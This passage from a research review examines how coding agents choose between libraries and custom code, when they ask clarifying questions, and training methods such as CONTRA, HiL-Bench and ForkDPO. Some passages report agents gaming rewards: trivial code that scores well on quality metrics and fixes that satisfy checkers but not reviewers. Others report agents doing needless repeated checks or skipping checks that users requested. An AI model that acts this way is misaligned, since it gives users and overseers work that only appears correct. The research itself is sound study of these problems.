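Suppose a small web service runs as a single process and looks up exchange rates from a slow supplier. An agent can write a cache for it in about 40 lines, with an expiry time for each rate and a limit on the number of entries. A reviewer can read all of it in a few minutes and test the behaviors that matter, which are expiry, the size limit, and the handling of simultaneous requests.

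The worst likely failure is an out-of-date exchange rate, and the developer can limit how old a rate gets by choosing a short expiry time. If the service later runs as several processes, each will have its own cache, and the caches may hold different rates. At that point it makes sense to replace the 40 lines with a shared cache such as Redis.

Now suppose an agent has to fix typos on wiki pages without touching the templates, which are reusable blocks in double curly brackets. Templates can contain other templates:

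`{{Infobox|weapon={{Item|Sword}}|armour=none}}`

A simple search pattern removes everything from the first opening brackets to the next closing ones. Here it stops after "Sword" and leaves `|armour=none}}` in the prose. The agent can fix this by adding one to a count at each opening pair, subtracting one at each closing pair, and ending the template when the count returns to zero.

But wiki markup has many more complications. Triple brackets mean something else, brackets inside a comment don't count, and editors sometimes forget to close a template. Very deep nesting can crash a parser that calls itself for each level, which is why one of Bun's tests has 25,000 nested tables. The agent also has to put the page back together without changing anything except the typo. Mwparserfromhell's developers have already dealt with parsing this markup, and the library is free.

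The table compares how many hours of a developer's time each option takes over three years. The numbers are invented, except for the parser's review time, which assumes 3,000 lines of code and tests at the same 300 lines an hour. The expected time lost to failures is the chance of a serious failure multiplied by the time to repair the damage. For the hand-written parser, that is 50% of 20 hours, or 10 hours.

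| | Cache, hand-written | Cache, library | Parser, hand-written | Parser, library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing or installing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Review | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Maintenance | 0.5 | 0.8 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Failures | 0.4 | 0.2 | 10 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1.2** | **1.6** | **33** | **3.1** |

For the cache, the difference is too small to matter, and slightly different assumptions would reverse it. For the parser, the library would still take far less time (3.1 hours against 17) if reviewing, maintaining and dealing with failures in the hand-written version took half as long. Writing the parser takes only one of the 33 hours, so better coding agents won't change the answer unless they also reduce the time spent on the other work.

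The developer could also simplify the parsing problem by having the bot skip every paragraph that contains markup, which takes only a few lines of code instead of a parser. The bot will miss typos in those paragraphs, but it won't break any templates. Building this version is reasonable because it is limited in scope and testable.

### When a guess is good enough

The earlier formula for when asking earns more than guessing also works for real users, with the cost of fixing a mistake in place of the lost reward. A question is worth asking if:

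chance of a wrong guess × cost of putting it right > cost of the question

Suppose an agent doesn't know which date format a report should use. It has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, and changing the format takes two minutes, so guessing adds an average of 36 seconds. Reading and answering a question would probably take the user longer than that. If the user has gone to lunch, the question could also hold up the work for an hour.

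Suppose the user asks the agent to delete "the old database", and there are two candidates. The agent is 95% sure which one the user means, but if it deletes the wrong one, restoring it would take 40 hours. Guessing would therefore lose an average of two hours, so the agent should ask, even though it is much more confident than it was about the date format. The case for asking is even stronger if there is no backup.

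A reward for passing tests doesn't capture this difference, because both wrong guesses score zero. That may be one reason agents in UnderSpecBench acted almost as often when a mistake could affect a shared system as when it couldn't.

When an agent guesses, it should tell the user what it assumed. A note such as "I left tax out of the totals" takes a few seconds to read, and a user who disagrees can correct it at once. A silent guess may go unnoticed until other work depends on it, when it will be much harder to fix. If the agent is about to build a lot on one assumption, it should mention the assumption before it starts.

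Agents can also make a wrong guess less damaging. For example, the agent could disconnect the database and leave deleting it for later. If the user is away, the agent can often ask its question and carry on with the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

### What OpenAI wants its models to do

OpenAI (2025) gives similar guidance in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In one example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

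OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself rather than ask about everything, while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. It should prefer reversible actions, keep them in proportion to the task and avoid unpleasant surprises. It must also weigh these aims against finishing the job quickly and well. OpenAI gives no threshold for when a question becomes worthwhile, so it leaves a lot to the model's judgement.

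Anthropic's approach also depends on the setting, since it trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations but offers developers a sample instruction for having Claude proceed on its best guess.

The Model Spec is a target that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't fully meet. The company has published tests for compliance, but says they cover only text conversations so far and that it measures agents' behaviour with internal tests. Outsiders therefore can't use the published tests to find out how often OpenAI's coding agents ask before doing something they can't undo.

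## What makes agents reuse more and ask better?

The easiest thing for a user to change is the agent's instructions. Claude Code and Codex both load a project instruction file before they start, and the user can add a line to it telling the agent to prefer libraries or to ask when something is unclear.

### Instructions and settings

*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026) describes a plan to test whether instructions to prefer existing libraries work in Claude Code and Codex. Lulla and Zhang registered the plan before collecting any data, so the paper has no results yet.

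The test has five projects, each in Python and JavaScript, with five stages per project. Every stage needs at least one function that a well-known package provides. In the web server project, for example, the agent has to parse incoming requests, which it could do with the Python package h11 or with its own code. The main comparisons are:

- **Instruction file:** none, one that tells the agent to "prefer reusing existing libraries over custom implementations", or one with the opposite preference.
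- **Strength:** a mild preference for a library, or a ban on writing the function by hand.
- **Delivery:** the same instruction in the project file, or in a "Skill" that the agent has to decide to open.
- **Search:** with or without a tool that looks up packages by what they do.
- **Permissions:** whether an agent that can request approval pauses to ask about its choice of library.

Each combination runs once, unless a trial with repeated runs shows that the agents' choices often vary. They may well vary, since the models in Ong and Vikati's study didn't always choose the same tool when a request was repeated, although the choice between building and buying could be more consistent. The projects also include a Redis-like store and a Unix-like shell, which people often write from scratch as an exercise, so an agent might assume it is meant to build everything itself.

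General requests for good code seem to help little. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and retested ten techniques on four models. When the models had one attempt per task, asking for quality increased the number of problems automatic checkers found and left complexity almost unchanged. A more specific instruction may work better, as the list of functions and line of encouragement did in RepoReuse.

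Letting models ask questions doesn't achieve much by itself either. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 419 programming tasks with missing requirements and 80 complete ones. When the prompt let a model either ask a question or write the code, the models covered an average of 19% of the questions that needed asking. GPT-5.5 rarely asked, and although 59% of its questions were useful, they covered only 15% of the gaps.

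### A second agent that looks for gaps

An agent busy writing code may not notice what it doesn't know. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) therefore splits the work between two agents. One explores the project and edits the code, while the other follows its progress and looks for missing information. The paper tests this setup on a version of SWE-bench Verified with details removed from the issues.

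The two-agent version solved 69.4% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs. The other figures in the table come from *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a guide to configuring Codex that summarises a revised version of the paper.

| Tasks solved | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Details missing, nobody to ask | 54.8% | – |
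| One agent that can ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Two agents | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Complete issue | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With Claude, the pair asked questions on 69% of the tasks, about three per task. It solved 77% of the rest, almost the same share as an agent with nobody to ask, so not asking didn't lower its success rate there. Together with the overall scores, this implies that the questions raised success on the tasks where it did ask from about 44% to 66%.

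Kimi K2.6 reached the same overall score as Claude, but a user would have had to answer more than three times as many questions. It asked on 87% of the tasks, with nearly nine questions each time. The guide recommends telling agents never to guess at anything they can't determine from the project, but it cites no test of this instruction, which could make a model like Kimi ask even more questions.

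The benefit was much smaller when Fang and colleagues retested the approach on their own tasks. The second agent raised the share of gaps covered from 19% to 24%, but it also raised the share of unnecessary questions. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different and the retest scored the questions rather than the finished code. But they suggest that a second agent won't help equally on all tasks.

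### Testing a question before asking it

Fang and colleagues propose a stricter filter, CONTRA, which keeps a question only if the answer would change what the program does:

1. The model lists as many possible questions as it can, with two plausible answers to each.
2. It drops questions that have nothing to do with the required behaviour, and those that the task description already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second.
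4. It runs all six on the same inputs. The question survives if at least two programs in each group agree on an output and the two groups' outputs differ.
5. It asks the surviving questions one at a time, up to five, and skips any that an earlier answer has settled.

Suppose a task asks for a sales report without mentioning tax. Programs that include tax will print different totals from those that don't, so a question about tax passes the test. Asking whether to store the sales in a list or a dictionary would probably fail it, because the report would look the same either way.

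The three programs per answer are meant to guard against bugs. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, writes several programs from the original request and asks about any differences between them. But programs can also differ because one is wrong, and most of ClarifyGPT's questions were unnecessary.

| Average of four models | Useful questions (precision) | Gaps covered (recall) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
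| Second agent | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

CONTRA did best on all three measures but still missed most of the gaps. It also needs a lot of computation, since ten candidate questions could require 60 programs before work on the task begins. That may be reasonable for a function that runs in a second, but less so for a change to a large application. A Claude Code plugin based on the method lets users try it without training a model.

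### Feedback while the agent writes

A harness can also measure the code as it grows. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026), a program checked every function an agent had just changed and reported those with a cyclomatic complexity above 6. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, so each extra "if" adds to it. The agent could then simplify the code before continuing.

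They measured the result with an "erosion" score, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with a complexity above 10. Each function counts in proportion to:

complexity × √(lines of code)

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, and another with a complexity of 4 and 9 lines. Their weights are 72 (12 × √36) and 12 (4 × √9), so the erosion score is 72 / 84, or 86%.

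The comparison group got reminders at the same points, with the same general instructions but no measurements. The table shows erosion in that group and how much complexity reports reduced it.

| | Commit0, reminder only | Change with reports | SlopCodeBench, reminder only | Change with reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.1% | −12.3 points | 43.0% | −42.8 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 23.1% | −12.0 points | 53.0% | −52.9 points |
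| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.2% | −7.0 points | 4.6% | −4.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 31.1% | −26.6 points | 69.6% | −69.2 points |

Reports nearly eliminated erosion on SlopCodeBench, where agents keep extending their own programs. For Claude Haiku 5.5, most of the reduction came from the reminder, which lowered erosion by 38 points. Adding the reports lowered it by another 4.5.

Some of the improvement is cosmetic. If the agent splits the function with a complexity of 12 into two with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion drops to zero even though the program keeps the same branches. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-use helper functions back into the code that called them, only 8% to 18% of the reduction on SlopCodeBench remained for three of the models. But those models' programs also had 14% to 21% fewer branches overall, so they did become simpler.

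When agents also got reports on which lines their tests had missed, there was no clear effect on correctness. The share of hidden tests passed changed by an estimated +3.1 percentage points on Commit0 (95% interval −0.1 to +6.3) and −1.7 on SlopCodeBench (−3.6 to +0.1). A second analysis of the SlopCodeBench results did find a small loss, so the feedback may slightly reduce correctness.

None of this measures reuse directly. Verbosity, which includes duplicated code, improved for the same three models on SlopCodeBench, but an agent can write a tidy parser when it should have imported one. A similar report could include the name of an existing function that resembles the one the agent just wrote. The similarity scores in *More Code, Less Reuse* might help find such functions, though false alarms would be common.

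### Libraries that agents find easier to use

Poor library design can discourage reuse. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, 2026), agents designed libraries for 15 tasks, and three other agents then wrote programs with them. The three agents adopted the libraries but often rewrote features the libraries already had, mainly because the libraries were rigid or awkward rather than incomplete.

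When the designers got guidance on writing for agents and could test their libraries on other agents, the resulting programs were simpler and scored better. A team whose agents keep duplicating its helper functions could try the same approach and watch where an agent gets stuck. This might reveal obstacles like the awkward tuples in the seaborn example from RepoReuse. However, the approach only helps with code the team controls, and agents also underused the libraries people had written.

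### Training agents to ask

Developers can also train the model itself. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on HiL-Bench tasks, each with several planted blockers. The reward was:

reward = 0.3 × useful questions − 0.1 × useless questions + share of blockers found

On a task with five blockers, an agent that finds four of them with five questions earns a reward of 1.2 − 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.9. If it needs 50 questions to find the same four, it earns 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8 = −2.6. An agent that never asks earns zero, whether or not its code works, because the reward has no term for solving the task.

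Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of a model on database tasks and software tasks, with 120 tasks for training and 30 for testing in each domain. In *HiL-Bench*, a blog post about the work, they report that Ask-F1, which combines precision and recall, rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. Pass rates also rose even though the reward ignored passing, which is good evidence that better questions led to better solutions.

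Training on one domain also improved the model's questions in the other, but by less. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to recognise uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than rules specific to databases or software. But both domains use the same tool for asking, a simulated user and a similar number of blockers, so the model could have partly learned that asking helps in this setting. Testing it with a different kind of user, on tasks where some requests are complete, would help settle this.

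The reward could also teach a model to ask too much. With four blockers, a useful question earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the coverage score, or 0.55 in total, and a useless one costs 0.1. If p is the chance that a question is useful, asking pays when:

0.55p > 0.1(1 − p)

This is true whenever p is above about 15%, so a model can earn more by asking even if five out of six of its questions are useless. Every training task also contained blockers, so the model never saw a task where it should ask nothing. Increasing the penalty to 0.3 would raise the threshold to about 35%, and adding tasks without blockers would give the model practice at not asking.

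Sun and colleagues also found that once their reward included a penalty for burdensome questions, more of the model's sessions put little burden on the user.

### Rewarding questions that users can answer

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a smaller model (8 billion parameters) only to ask questions. The model reads a vague software issue and asks all its questions at once. A separate coding agent then starts work with the answers.

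To find out which questions help, they removed different kinds of information from issues and looked at how success changed over 700 attempts. Error messages and other details of the failure seemed to matter most, although the estimates overlapped too much to establish a firm ranking. The training reward is the average of four scores:

- the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer
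- the share that aren't generic or repetitive
- the share that the user could answer, judged by whether the complete issue contains the answer
- how much the requested kind of information tends to help

A set of questions that fails one check earns nothing for the later ones. The researchers didn't reward solved tasks directly because they would have had to run the coding agent in full for each set of questions, which can take up to 30 steps.

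| | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Trained 8B model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Complete issue | 41.6% | – |

The small model did about as well as GPT-5, with a difference of only three of the 250 test issues, and asked 41% fewer questions. It closed three quarters of the gap in success between having no answers and having the complete issue. About 26% of its questions were about the error itself, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. On one issue it asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't have answered.

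Without the score for answerability, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. That can't be the full explanation, because GPT-5 nano's questions were no more answerable than those from the version without the score, yet they raised success to 29.6%.

This model has to ask its questions before anyone has explored the code, which badly hurt Claude's performance in HiL-Bench. A separate question-asker is therefore probably best suited to bug reports, where the missing details are easy to predict. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes another possible reward, for questions that reduce uncertainty about what the user wants, but the paper studies agents that do tasks such as booking services, not coding agents.

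### Why a penalty for needless work failed

Training agents not to check too much is harder than training them to ask more. Luo and colleagues' penalty for excessive checks failed because an attempt earned the reward only if its checking was proportionate at every silent fork. On open-ended tasks, all the attempts in most groups scored the same, so those groups gave GRPO no differences in reward to learn from.

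The problem grows with the length of the task. No attempt earned the reward in 26% of groups where the typical attempt took at most four commands, compared with 85% of groups where it took more than 15. But the model could usually find an acceptable action if given more tries. When Luo and colleagues had it choose again at the step where it first did too much, at least one of 12 tries was acceptable in 264 of 317 cases.

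They therefore moved the training signal to that step. Their method, ForkDPO, works like this:

1. A program replays a successful attempt and finds the first excessive action, such as rerunning a test that has already passed.
2. The model tries again from the same point until it does only what the task still requires. That means running a check that is due, or submitting if none is.
3. Training on the pair makes the proportionate action more likely relative to the excessive one.
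4. Other pairs teach the model to run a required check instead of submitting too early.

The table shows results on open-ended tasks from projects the model hadn't trained on. For comparison, the researchers also trained a copy on the same number of pairs, but the pairs meant to reduce excess came from random steps.

| | Before | Random steps | ForkDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with excess or missing checks | 70.3% | 67.7% | 58.9% |
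| Runs of the whole test suite | 53.6% | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Other excess or missing checks | 16.7% | 14.6% | 6.3% |
| Tasks passed | 94.3% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| Median time | 143 s | 128 s | 90 s |

ForkDPO mostly stopped repeated tests and extra checks but had almost no effect on the habit of running the whole test suite. It needed 488 pairs and less than an hour of training updates, while the failed penalty took 9.5 hours.

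The size of the improvement is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 19.8 points. The model in the penalty experiment started at 59.4%, about where ForkDPO ended, so the two experiments' starting rates differed by about as much as ForkDPO lowered the rate. The comparison with random steps is more reliable because both copies started from the same measured rate.

Training only against excess also made the agent skip checks that users had asked for. In an earlier version without the pairs for required checks, this happened in up to 11.9% of test runs. On tasks like those in training, the agent completed only 70% as instructed, down from 99%. Adding those pairs fixed both problems in that round, although the final model still skipped a required check in 1.6% of runs whose instructions stated how much to check.

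### What a reward for reuse would need

There seems to be no published study that trains coding agents directly to reuse libraries. The simplest approach would be to add points for reuse to the usual reward for passing tests, but an agent could then earn points for code that doesn't work.

Suppose an agent earns 0.5 for passing the tests and 0.5 for calling a suitable library. An agent that calls the library but fails the tests scores the same as one that passes with its own code. Masud and colleagues advise against letting such extra scores make up for failed tests. A developer could instead reward reuse only when the code passes, for example by giving 1 point for a pass and up to 0.2 more for reuse. Even if every attempt passed, their rewards could still differ, so GRPO could compare them.

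Even then, an agent could import a package it barely needs, or call an existing function and ignore the result. Rewards for code quality have had similar problems. Kadam found that some models trained on a single automatic quality score learned to write trivial code, since an empty function has low complexity, no duplication and no style errors. In other cases, fixes satisfied the automatic checker but not human reviewers. Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any aspect of quality other than the one they were trying to improve, so most would have missed such side effects.

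ForkDPO's pairs may be a better model for training reuse, but somebody would have to decide which custom code is needless. A program can easily detect that a test has already passed, but judging whether a project needs its own cache takes knowledge of the project. RepoReuse offers a starting point because its tasks come with a list of functions that a good solution can call. A pair could contrast calling one of these functions with rewriting it. Other pairs should favour a few lines of custom code over a large new dependency, or the agent might learn to install a package for everything.
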